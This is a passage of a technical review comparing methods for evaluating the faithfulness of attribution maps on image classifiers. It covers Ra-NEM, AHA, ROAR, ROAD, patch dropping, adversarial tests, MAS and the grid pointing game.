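| Information Bottleneck Attribution | adds noise to limit what the classifier can use | 0.531 | 0.455 (no transformer) |
| NEMt | earlier masking network that selects a set of pixels | 0.505 | 0.423 |
| RISE | hides random parts of the photograph | 0.568 | 0.422 |
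| Grad-CAM++ | weights the last convolutional grids | 0.484 | 0.390 |
| Smooth Pixel Mask | searches for the best 10% of the image | 0.436 | 0.386 |
| Integrated Gradients | averages gradients along a path | 0.397 | 0.374 |
| Grad-SHAP | averages gradients over random references | 0.389 | 0.343 |
| Plain gradients | one backward pass | 0.396 | 0.294 |

Ra-NEM's average covers all four classifiers, but the average for the runner-up, Information Bottleneck Attribution, covers only the three convolutional networks, because Møller and colleagues had no version of it for the transformer. On those three networks, Ra-NEM averages 0.490 and Information Bottleneck Attribution averages 0.455. Among methods tested on all four classifiers, NEMt ranks second at 0.423. Ra-NEM scored highest on every classifier except VGG16, where it came fifth.

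Ra-NEM's lead on ResNet50 is less certain. Its difference from RISE was not significant at p < 0.001, although the other differences were. When Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM five more times with the same settings, it scored between 0.581 and 0.602, below the 0.607 in the main results. The average was 0.591, compared with 0.568 for RISE.

A separate comparison in the same paper probably overstates Ra-NEM's advantage over gradient methods. Møller and colleagues tested whether those methods could catch up if a filter called FORgrad removed high-frequency noise from the gradients. They label the comparison as ResNet50 only, but the unfiltered scores are identical to the averages over all four classifiers. If the filtered scores are also averages, Integrated Gradients with the filter (0.407) should be compared with Ra-NEM's average of 0.494, not its ResNet50 score of 0.607. Ra-NEM would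 still be ahead, but by 0.087 instead of 0.200.

### Amortized Hybrid Attribution

Schinagl and colleagues also train a second network on the scores, but their method, Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), includes deletion as well as insertion in the training goal. They trained the network on the ImageNet training set, so all 50,000 validation images were new to it. Training for one classifier took about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards.

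The AHA network processes the photograph with DINOv3, a separate pretrained vision network, and also receives the number of the class to explain. It does not use the classifier's internal representations. During training, the software averages the map's scores within each cell of a grid and ranks the cells instead of individual pixels. The grid varies from 7 by 7 to 28 by 28 cells so that the network does not adapt to one layout.

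To make the ranking trainable, the software replaces the sorted list with a table that gives each cell a degree of membership in each rank. It starts with the negative squared distance between a cell's score and the ideal score for each rank, adds Gumbel noise, and converts the results to positive numbers. It then alternately rescales the rows and columns until every row and column sums to approximately 1. The sum of a cell's memberships in the first k ranks determines how much of it the software removes or restores at step k. Training minimises the deletion score minus the insertion score, estimated from 16 steps per photograph, plus a small penalty for isolated bright spots.

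AHA can also refine its map for a particular photograph by taking a few more training steps on that photograph, using the classifier's responses. This raises the scores but takes longer.

Schinagl and colleagues compared AHA with other methods on two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, which split photographs into patches 16 and 32 pixels wide. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score for the predicted class, averaged over black, grey and blurred fills.

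| Method | How it works | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | Seconds per map, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, three refinement steps | trained on the scores, then adjusted to the photograph | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.547 |
| TIS | removes subsets of patches | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.167 |
| AHA, no refinement | trained on the scores | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.016 |
| MDA | searches for the best-scoring patch order for each photograph | 0.46 | 0.40 | 13.645 |
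| Integrated Gradients | averages gradients along a path | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.251 |
| Grad-CAM | weights grids of internal features | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.014 |

Without refinement, AHA is behind TIS overall on both transformers, even though TIS was not trained on the scores. AHA has a better deletion score than TIS but a worse insertion score. Its main advantage is speed, since it takes about a seventieth of the time TIS takes on ViT-B/16. Refinement puts AHA ahead overall, but only by optimising the test score on the test photograph itself.

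An unrefined AHA map is a prediction of how the classifier would respond, made without running it on altered versions of the photograph. Schinagl and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of ViT-B/16 on photographs in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle. The copy correctly identified all the sunglasses photographs that had the circle. In their example, an AHA network trained for the original classifier marked ordinary features of the class and missed the circle. The map shifted towards the circle only after refinement with the fine-tuned copy. The mistake is understandable, since the network had not been trained for the copy, but it means that an unrefined map can become unfaithful if someone updates the classifier.

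Schinagl and colleagues also used AHA networks to explain a classifier other than the one they were trained for. On correctly classified photographs, a network trained for ViT-B/32 scored 0.650 when it explained ViT-B/16, compared with 0.715 for the network trained for ViT-B/16. The lower score still beat MDA's 0.624, although MDA ran a separate search on ViT-B/16 for each photograph. They suggest that classifiers that get the answer right tend to use similar evidence. Alternatively, a map may get most of its score from locating the object and less from details specific to one classifier.

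### Training for the score

The main objection to both methods is that a high score is weaker evidence of faithfulness once a method has been trained to achieve it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) explains that a score's validity can "wear off" over time, because a score that tracks quality well among existing systems may not do so among new systems designed to raise it.

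In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) tested the objection on ImageNet classifiers with a method that searches directly for the map with the highest insertion score for each photograph. The method had the best insertion score on every network they evaluated, but its maps were fragmented and noisy. The same search could produce the target prediction from a completely black image, which contains nothing to explain.

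They then checked whether the classifier recognised the partly restored photographs in the same way as the originals. In ResNet50's last block of layers there are 2,048 channels, each of which responds to a learned pattern. Zhang and McMillan switched off the channels that mattered most for the original photograph, one at a time, until the probability of the class fell below half its starting value. They kept those channels off and measured the insertion score again:

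ρ = insertion score with the channels off / normal insertion score

For the maps from the unrestricted search, ρ was about 0.79 to 0.82 on the convolutional networks, so around 80% of the insertion score remained after a change that more than halved the classifier's confidence on the original photograph. The classifier was largely using different internal features to recognise the partial images, so a high insertion score did not show which features it had used to recognise the original photograph.

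In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed a related problem with text classifiers. They used two scores that resemble deletion and insertion. Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency is the change when only those words remain. They added a detector for texts with words removed, and changed the classifier's output on those texts to improve the scores. Predictions and explanations for the original texts stayed essentially the same. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME on the unmodified classifier.

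This kind of cheating cannot happen with Ra-NEM or AHA because they leave the classifier unchanged. The experiment is still relevant because it shows that a classifier can behave completely differently on altered inputs than on the originals. Zhang and McMillan's result is more directly relevant, but they did not test Ra-NEM or AHA, and there are reasons to expect less of a problem with those methods. A network that must produce maps for new photographs is less able to exploit the quirks of each one. Schinagl and colleagues also rank grid cells during training, partly because they expected a pixel-level version to exploit weaknesses in the classifier. However, a network could still learn to exploit weaknesses that recur across photographs.

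### Checks beyond the training goal

Møller and colleagues reply that Ra-NEM is not tied to one version of the test. They train it with several fill values and set sizes, and it ranked first of three methods on ConvNeXt whether they filled the removed pixels with noise, zeros or a blur. This is hardly an independent check, because the training uses all three fills. Versions trained with a single fill provide a better one. On ConvNeXt, a version trained only with noise scored 0.465 on the usual test, which uses zeros and a blur, compared with 0.468 for the version trained with all three. Ra-NEM evidently does not need training on the test's fill values, although it is still trained for the same kind of test.

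Another reported measure is the minimal deletion set, the smallest share of the image that must be removed before the predicted class changes. The average for Ra-NEM was 17% on ResNet50 and 21% on ConvNeXt, compared with 24% and 44% for RISE. This check is only slightly independent. The most important pixels are replaced with zeros, much as in the deletion test, but only the point at which the class changes is recorded. The principle is also the same as in Ra-NEM's training, although training always keeps the top pixels and this check removes them.

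Two other checks don't involve removing pixels. When Møller and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights, Ra-NEM's maps changed almost completely, as they should. The maps also changed less on average than those of other methods when the researchers added slight noise to the photograph. Both results are independent of the training goal, but neither shows that the maps mark the right pixels; a map that never changed, for example, would score perfectly on the noise check.

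Schinagl and colleagues provide a more informative comparison by testing AHA without refinement on two scores not used in its training. They used 5,000 validation images that ViT-B/16 classified with high confidence. MAS, a variant of deletion and insertion, also accounts for the size of the map's values. ROAD replaces removed pixels with noisy estimates based on their surroundings, so that the shape of the removed area gives the classifier less information. The table shows the difference between the two halves of each test, so higher is better.

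| Method | Trained or optimised on deletion and insertion | Insertion minus deletion | MAS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, no refinement | yes | 0.716 | 0.471 | 0.555 |
| MDA | yes | 0.624 | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| TIS | no | 0.565 | 0.230 | 0.543 |
| ViT-CX | no | 0.486 | 0.174 | 0.463 |

AHA leads TIS by 0.151 on the score it was trained for, but by only 0.012 on ROAD. MDA is ahead of TIS on insertion minus deletion and behind it on ROAD. ROAD scores are generally closer together, so the gaps aren't directly comparable, but AHA and MDA, which both optimise deletion and insertion, lose much of their advantage over TIS. We would expect this if part of the advantage came from fitting the particular test. AHA still ranks first on ROAD, which suggests that its training did more than fit the test. The large gaps on MAS are less informative because MAS keeps the basic deletion and insertion procedure.

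Schinagl and colleagues also compared AHA's maps with human-drawn outlines of the objects. AHA did better than TIS and nearly as well as MDA. They take this as evidence that the maps are not an artefact of the training goal. The outlines are independent of that goal, but they test plausibility rather than faithfulness. Neither Schinagl's group nor Møller's checked whether the classifier uses the same internal features for the partial images as for the original photographs, a test that Zhang and McMillan's search failed.

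## The case that the test must be repaired first

Other researchers agree that removing pixels can test an attribution map, but object to how the standard test removes them. A photograph with blacked-out pixels is out of distribution, or unlike the images in the classifier's training data. If the probability of "goldfish" falls when the fish's head turns black, the classifier may have lost its evidence, or it may be reacting to a strange black patch. The deletion score does not separate the two effects. These researchers want to fix the test before they trust its rankings, and they have proposed several quite different repairs.

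### The distribution-shift objection

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A ResNet50's accuracy fell from about 77% on intact photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the altered photographs therefore still contained enough information to classify them, although this doesn't prove that the original network had ever used it.

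In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out half of each photograph in randomly chosen squares of 16 by 16 pixels. ResNet50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. In one example, it classified a flatworm covered in scattered black squares as a crossword puzzle. The network seemed to be classifying the pattern of squares rather than what was left of the photograph.

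This matters more because it affects attribution methods unequally, since different maps make differently shaped holes. Grad-CAM's coarse grid produces a few large holes. A noisy map produces many tiny ones, which disrupt edges and textures throughout the photograph. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) averaged deletion scores over 15 combinations of dataset and network. A map of random numbers scored 0.302, better than eight of the 14 real methods, including Grad-CAM at 0.310.

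### Remove and retrain (ROAR)

Hooker and colleagues proposed to make the holes familiar to the classifier. Their test, ROAR, is short for "remove and retrain" and works as follows:

1. Use an attribution method to make a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour. Do this for 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, which gives five altered versions of the dataset.
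3. Train a new classifier from scratch on each version, and measure its accuracy on test images altered in the same way. Repeat the training five times to even out chance differences.
4. Rank the attribution methods by how far the accuracy falls.

The first test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. The features were removed in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would if the informative features had been removed first. With retraining, accuracy held steady until the informative features began to be removed.

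The table shows the accuracy of the retrained ResNet50 networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images for some of the methods. Lower accuracy is better, because it means that the removed pixels were harder to do without.

| Pixels removed according to | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 72.7% | 69.1% | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 72.9% | 71.6% | 65.9% |
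| Plain gradients | 72.9% | 71.0% | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| Guided Backprop | 72.3% | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on plain gradients | 69.4% | 41.6% | 11.1% |
| VarGrad, on plain gradients | 69.2% | 39.2% | 10.4% |

Removing pixels at random did more damage than removing the ones that three well-known methods ranked highest. The only exception in the table is Guided Backprop when 10% of the pixels were removed. This method is a variant of plain gradients that blocks negative values on their way back through the network. SmoothGrad also did worse than random overall. Two variants did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps for the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of those maps. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, but could not explain why.

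ROAR requires 25 full training runs on ImageNet for every attribution method, five on each of five versions of the dataset. Many researchers don't have enough computing power for this. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), for example, reports ROAR results only for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, because of the computation required.

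The more fundamental objection is that ROAR tests a different classifier from the one the maps explain. If a network recognises cars by the asphalt around them, a faithful map marks the road. But when ROAR removes the road from every training photograph and trains a new network, that network can learn to recognise the cars instead. Accuracy then hardly falls, and the faithful map gets a poor score. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

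Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the evaluated model is not the original one, but argued that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't drop, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels contained the same information. They expected to detect such redundancy as a sudden fall in accuracy once the last copy of the information was removed. That works for a handful of artificial features, but photographs are so redundant that removing 90% of the pixels at random lowered accuracy by only 13 percentage points. A bad ROAR score is therefore weaker evidence about a map's faithfulness than a good one.

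Song, Cha and Seo (2023) argue in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that even a good score can be misleading. They processed finished maps without consulting the classifier or the data. By a theorem of information theory, such processing cannot add information about the classifier, yet it often improved the ROAR score. They traced this to a bias towards blurry maps, which they found on three datasets, of small photographs, house numbers and birds. Similarly, in the 2021 CIFAR-10 experiment, smoothing one method's maps brought them up to the level of Grad-CAM. Blurring could improve a map's ranking of pixels by averaging out noise, so a higher score is not always a mistake. But a method may also do well on ROAR simply because its maps are smooth.

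### Remove and debias (ROAD)

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identified another problem with retraining: the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. Suppose a classifier has to tell whether an object is on the left or right of a photograph. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. A retrained network can get the answer from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

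They described this leak with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reveals about B. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are gone, and x′ the photograph after filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is the information about the class that a retrained classifier can extract, which determines the test result. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, the only part the test should measure. The second term is the information in the shape of the hole. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who has already seen the filled photograph. If the fill is a single colour, the mask is visible, so the third term is zero and the information in the shape counts in full.

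The leak can be very large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, with no pixel values. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full photographs. This could partly explain why random maps did so well on ROAR, since random masks contain no information about the class.

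Their solution is to make the holes hard to see. They call the procedure noisy linear imputation. It assumes that each removed pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with the four direct neighbours counting twice as much as the diagonal ones:

x_p = (1/6) · Σ_{q ∈ D(p)} x_q + (1/12) · Σ_{q ∈ G(p)} x_q

Here p is the removed pixel, D(p) is the set of its four direct neighbours, and G(p) is the set of its four diagonal neighbours.

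Each removed pixel has one such equation. The equations for neighbouring removed pixels depend on each other, so the software solves them all together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot learn to detect the exact averages. A network trained to detect filled pixels made almost no errors when the fill was a single colour, but far more when the pixels were filled by this method.

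Rong and colleagues then checked whether the test gave consistent rankings. They ranked eight methods on CIFAR-10, removing the most relevant pixels first in one version and the least relevant first in another. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

| Rankings compared | Single-colour fill | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
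| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With a single-colour fill, the two orders of removal gave unrelated rankings. Nielsen and colleagues similarly found that the methods that did best on deletion could do worst on insertion. Noisy linear imputation removed much of the disagreement between the two orders. It also meant that retraining barely changed the ranking, so Rong and colleagues dropped retraining and named the result ROAD, for "remove and debias". ROAD took about 33 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with more than an hour for ROAR.

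These results are about reliability, not validity. Rong and colleagues note that perfect agreement between the two orders may not be desirable, because a method could be good at finding irrelevant pixels and poor at finding relevant ones. Agreement between the orders also does not show that ROAD ranks methods the same way on another classifier.

Song and colleagues found that blurry maps also tend to score well in ROAD. The fill may contribute to this. When a map's top pixels are scattered, each tiny hole has intact neighbours whose average is close to the original value, so little information is lost. With a smooth map, the test removes a large area whose interior cannot be recovered this way. Petsiuk and colleagues had avoided a blurred fill in their deletion test for much the same reason.

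Rong and colleagues developed ROAD on CIFAR-10 and on Food-101, which has larger photographs, but others have since applied it to ImageNet. Schinagl and colleagues used it to check AHA and found that AHA's lead shrank considerably. Concern about leaks now also affects how researchers present new methods. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduce a version of Integrated Gradients that adds the broad structure of a photograph before the fine detail, in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. Their evaluations include removal, retraining, "leakage-aware" and localization tests, and they treat the faithfulness of the maps as an empirical question that the mathematics of their method cannot settle.

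### Fine-tuning on images with a deleted patch

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, kept the idea of training on altered images but avoided making a new classifier for every method. Their in-domain single-deletion score divides each photograph into 16 patches and never removes more than one:

1. Fine-tune a trained classifier on ImageNet, setting one randomly chosen patch to zero in half of the training photographs.
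2. For each validation photograph, delete each of the 16 patches in turn and record how far the logit of the class falls.
3. Add up the map's scores within each patch.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the 16 totals and the 16 falls, and average it over all 50,000 photographs.

In symbols, the score is

(1/N) · Σ_n r( ⟨A_n(p_m)⟩, ⟨f(x_n) − f(x_n without p_m)⟩ )

where A_n(p_m) is the map's total for patch m of photograph n, f is the logit, r is the Spearman correlation, and the angle brackets denote the list over all patches. Suppose there are only four patches and that deleting them lowers the logit by 5, 3, 1 and 0. A map that gives them totals of 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.0 has two neighbouring ranks the wrong way round, so its correlation is 0.8.

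The location of the deleted patch is random during training, so it contains no information about the class. The falls in step 2 don't depend on the map, so researchers can measure them once and use them for every attribution method. Fine-tuning a ResNet50 took about seven hours.

Hesse and colleagues compared 23 attribution methods. The best one for an ordinary ResNet50, a version of Integrated Gradients with a random reference image, scored only 0.25. BagNet-33 scored 0.797. This network classifies small pieces of the photograph separately and averages the results, so it comes with its own attribution map. Because this design makes each patch's contribution fairly clear, it is reassuring that the test gives a high score to a map that shows those contributions.

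They also found that using absolute values made the better methods worse, which supports DEEL's advice to keep the sign. With ROAR, by contrast, Hooker and colleagues had found that squaring the scores, which also discards the sign, helped slightly. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the sign matters most when the altered photograph is still close to the original, and that the size of the score matters more once much of the photograph is missing. They tested this by recomputing the map after every step of the ordinary deletion procedure, so that it always described a nearly identical image, and the signed versions of three methods did best.

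The test ranked the methods fairly similarly with and without fine-tuning (Spearman correlation 0.89). One missing patch evidently disturbs the model less than the large holes in the deletion test. But fine-tuning did change the order near the top, moving versions of Integrated Gradients ahead of Grad-CAM and its relatives, which did best without it.

The fine-tuned network also differs slightly from the original. Hesse and colleagues report that accuracy on intact photographs barely changed, from 76.1% to 76.9%. The probability of the target class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between ResNet50 and VGG16. They take this as a sign that the two versions use very similar features. But the change is more than a third of the difference between two unrelated networks, which is quite a lot for a test of what one particular network used.

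Another problem is that deleting one patch at a time misses redundant features. If the car classifier needs only one of the two wheels, deleting either one leaves the other, so the test would score both as unimportant. Hesse and colleagues accept this as a necessary simplification. The test also cannot measure fine detail. When they used 64 patches instead of 16, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to tell apart.

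### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

Jain and colleagues avoid filling in removed pixels by using vision transformers. A convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so something has to replace the ones removed. A vision transformer can run on an incomplete set of patches because each patch is labelled with its position. Researchers can therefore remove part of a photograph by leaving out the corresponding patches, without choosing a replacement colour.

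One experiment compared a ResNet50 with blacked-out patches and a small vision transformer, ViT-S, with dropped patches, on 10,000 validation images. The ResNet50 quickly changed its predictions even when the least relevant patches were removed first. By the time a quarter of the image was gone, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the photograph. The transformer usually kept its original prediction when large parts were missing, and when it did change, it tended to pick a related class.

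They then removed the image patches that LIME maps ranked highest and counted how many predictions changed. They tested each network with four sets of maps: its own, those made for a copy trained from a different random start, those made for the other type of network, and random ones. On ResNet50, all four sets changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish a real map from a random one. On the transformer, its own maps changed the most predictions, followed by those made for its copy, and the other two sets had little effect. We would hope to see this second pattern, because a faithful map should be specific to its classifier.

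The comparison has two weaknesses. LIME makes its maps by switching patches off, much as the test does, so the result may be less clear for methods that work differently. Transformers also tolerate hidden regions better in general, so the way patches are removed may not explain the whole gap between the transformer and ResNet50.

Jain and colleagues also retrained both networks on photographs with half the patches missing. Retraining fixed the problem for ResNet50, whose own maps now did best, but made little difference to the transformer. This is good evidence that dropped patches do little to disrupt a transformer, even one that wasn't trained on them.

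This repair, dropping patches, doesn't work for convolutional networks. A study that compares methods on ResNet50 and a transformer would need a different kind of removal for each, and any difference between the two rankings of methods might come from the removal. Dropping patches also cannot test how a map orders the pixels within a patch, so it suits coarse maps better than fine ones.

### Adversarial perturbations

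Nieradzik and colleagues replace removal with changes too small to see. An adversarial perturbation is a slight alteration designed to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Their test uses a simple recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Here L is the loss, which rises as the probability of the correct class falls, and ε is 1/255. Each colour value in the photograph, on a scale from 0 to 255, goes up or down by 1, whichever raises the loss. This is often enough to change the prediction. The software then restores the original pixels in the order the map ranks them, most important first, and records the probability of the correct class after each step. A larger area under the curve of these probabilities indicates a better map. The test excludes photographs if the perturbation does not change the prediction.

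The comparison covered 14 attribution methods and two control maps, one made of random numbers and one made by an edge detector. It used five convolutional networks, each applied to ImageNet, pet photographs and chest X-rays, which gives 15 combinations of network and dataset. A sound test should rank the random map last and the edge detector's map just above it. The last column shows Kendall's tau, which measures how well the rankings from the 15 combinations agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

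| Test | Random map last | Edge detector second to last | Average agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0.236 |
| Insertion on a black canvas | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 0.353 |
| Insertion on a blurred canvas | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 0.432 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0.466 |

The adversarial test passed the control check every time, but its rankings were only slightly more consistent than those of blurred insertion, and the agreement varied widely between pairs of combinations. Its curves were also much smoother, with the probability rising or staying level in 97% of the steps, compared with about 65% for the other insertion tests. Nieradzik and colleagues consider this a sign that the images stay in distribution. That is reasonable up to a point, but the probability can also fall legitimately when a restored region contains evidence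 for another class.

SmoothGrad ranked first on all three datasets and plain gradients ranked second. This is a surprising result for plain gradients, which come last or nearly last in several removal tests. A short calculation suggests why. For small changes, the effect of the perturbation on the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ ε · Σ_i |∂L/∂x_i|

Restoring pixel i therefore lowers the loss by about ε · |∂L/∂x_i|. Restoring the pixels with the largest gradients first raises the probability fastest, and plain gradients rank the pixels in this same order when the sign is ignored. The test resembles gradient methods even more closely than the deletion test resembles RISE, so the success of gradient methods on it is weak evidence that they are more faithful.

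A test based on tiny changes also has the same weakness as plain gradients, which can be small for pixels that a confident prediction depends on. And although the perturbed photograph looks normal, it contains a pattern designed to mislead the classifier. Nieradzik and colleagues compare the change to a slight adjustment in brightness, but an ordinary adjustment in brightness would not change the prediction. The image's colours may be close to those in the training data while the image still differs from that data in ways that affect the network's output.

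### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

Deletion and insertion use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the result. The last repair, Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), also uses the size of the scores. Walker, Simon and colleagues proposed it in 2024 in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, arguing that a pixel's score should be proportional to its effect on the output.

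MAS follows the usual removal procedure and draws two curves. The first is the class probability, adjusted to run between 0 and 1 without reversing direction. The second is the share of the map's total score used so far. For insertion, after k steps this is

D_k = Σ_{i≤k} |A_i| / Σ_i |A_i|

where A_i is the score of the i-th group of pixels. For deletion, the second curve is 1 − D_k. The area between the two curves is a penalty, which MAS subtracts from the insertion score or adds to the deletion score.

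In the goldfish example, deleting the head removed two thirds of the initial probability, and deleting each of the other three regions removed a ninth. A map that assigned these shares would have a deletion penalty of zero. The map that gave the head 0.97 would have a penalty of about 0.16, and the one that spread its scores almost evenly would have a penalty of about 0.18.

The penalty can reverse a ranking. For a photograph of a warplane, a noisy variant of Integrated Gradients beat Guided Backprop on the unpenalised insertion curve, by 0.992 to 0.975. The penalty was 0.183 for the noisy map and 0.067 for Guided Backprop's cleaner one, so Guided Backprop won on MAS, by 0.908 to 0.809.

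Walker and colleagues also tested whether MAS ranks methods in the same order from one photograph to the next, using Krippendorff's alpha, for which 1 means full agreement and 0 means chance. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet101, alpha rose with MAS from 0.378 to 0.678 for deletion and from 0.479 to 0.634 for insertion. It rose less for insertion minus deletion, from 0.657 to 0.715. But the researchers ranked only three kinds of map for each network, which they chose because the maps looked very different. Three dissimilar maps are much easier to rank consistently than a dozen similar ones.

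MAS does not fix the distribution shift, because it still uses blackened and blurred photographs. Its penalty on low scores spread across the image can also be unfair, because a faithful map should be diffuse if the classifier uses faint evidence from the whole background. Guided Backprop consistently came first in the ResNet101 comparison but did worse than random removal at most levels on ROAR, so the two tests evidently measure different things.

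### What each repair assumes

SmoothGrad's results show how little the repaired tests agree. It ranked first on the adversarial test, and its combination with Integrated Gradients was among the best methods on ROAD. But it was worse than random on ROAR, and it lowered the single-deletion score of every method that Hesse and colleagues combined it with. These experiments used different datasets and networks, which may explain some of the conflict. But each repair also relies on an assumption that the original test did not make.

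| Repair | Further assumption |
|---|---|
| ROAR | A classifier trained from scratch on altered photographs depends on the same pixels as the original classifier. |
| ROAD | Averaging the surrounding pixels removes the information in a region, whatever its size and shape. |
| Single-deletion score | Fine-tuning does not change which features the classifier uses, and the effects of single patches are enough to judge a map. |
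| Patch dropping | A transformer handles a missing patch as missing information, and nothing smaller than a patch needs testing. |
| Adversarial perturbation | The pixels through which a tiny change can mislead the classifier are the ones it used for its prediction. |
| MAS | The output divides into shares that belong to particular pixels, even when their effects depend on one another. |

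## The case that natural images cannot settle the question

Researchers who repair the removal test usually judge a repair by whether it makes the rankings steadier or puts a random map last. Neither result shows that the top-ranked map is correct. When two repaired tests disagree, as they do about SmoothGrad, nobody can tell from the photographs which is right, because nobody knows the correct map for any of them. A third group of researchers concludes that nobody can validate a score on ordinary photographs, however carefully the pixels are removed. They prefer to test attribution methods in settings where they know at least part of the correct map, or to measure whether maps help people predict what a classifier will do.

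### The grid pointing game and DiFull

The grid pointing game joins several photographs into one image. In 2022, Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used two-by-two grids of ImageNet validation photographs, each from a different class. If the target class is "goldfish" and the goldfish is in the top left cell, a good map should put its positive scores in that cell. The localization score is the share that falls there:

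L = Σ_{p in target cell} A⁺(p) / Σ_{p in whole grid} A⁺(p)

Here A⁺(p) is the map's score for pixel p, or 0 if that score is negative. A perfect map gets 1, and a map with the same score everywhere gets 0.25. The test needs no object boxes, and it doesn't penalise a map for marking the background of the right photograph. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the classifier recognised with probability at least 0.99, so that each cell would contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others.

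Even in a grid of images, it is not certain which cells a correct map should mark. The classifier pools features from every position in the grid, so any cell can affect the output. In one grid, two cells showed different kinds of dog, and features of the second dog influenced the logit for the first. A map that marks both dogs gets a lower localization score, although it may be correct.

DiFull removes this doubt by changing the network. It passes each of the four photographs through the convolutional layers separately and gives each one its own copy of the final classification step. The output for the target cell has no connection to the other three cells, so any score outside the target cell is an error. Rao and colleagues also put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right cells. If both show goldfish, a method that highlights anything resembling one will mark both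 cells, but only one can have affected the output.

Each test used 2,000 maps per method, made with the networks VGG11 and ResNet18. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients were almost perfect on DiFull, because the gradient for a pixel with no connection to the output is exactly zero, but in the ordinary grid their positive scores were nearly as likely to fall outside the target cell as inside it. Grad-CAM localised well in the ordinary grid, but on DiFull it marked both copies of the class, because it averages the gradients over the whole grid before weighting the features. The sliding window method did well on DiFull, since covering an unconnected cell does not change the output.

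Rao and colleagues found that RISE did poorly on both tests. RISE scores a pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible. For a pixel in an unconnected cell, that average is about the same as the average output over all the masks, which is generally above zero. The pixel therefore gets a positive score even though it cannot affect the output. Using more masks would make the maps less noisy but would not remove this error.

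A good DiFull score is fairly weak evidence of faithfulness. It shows that a method does not attribute influence where none exists, but, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show whether the map marks the right pixels within the target cell. Grad-CAM also fails partly because the network has been altered, since averaging over the whole grid makes more sense when a single classification step covers the whole grid. DiPart, a milder version that lets neighbouring cells influence each other near their borders, gave very similar results, but it also gives each cell its own classification step, so it does not resolve this problem.

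Rao and colleagues found another reason to be careful with Grad-CAM's good results. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of a network, which is easier than tracing the output back to the pixels. When they applied Integrated Gradients to the same final layer, it localised about as well. On VGG11, even ordinary pixel-level Integrated Gradients localised better than Grad-CAM once they heavily blurred its maps.

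### Where the grid game and deletion disagree

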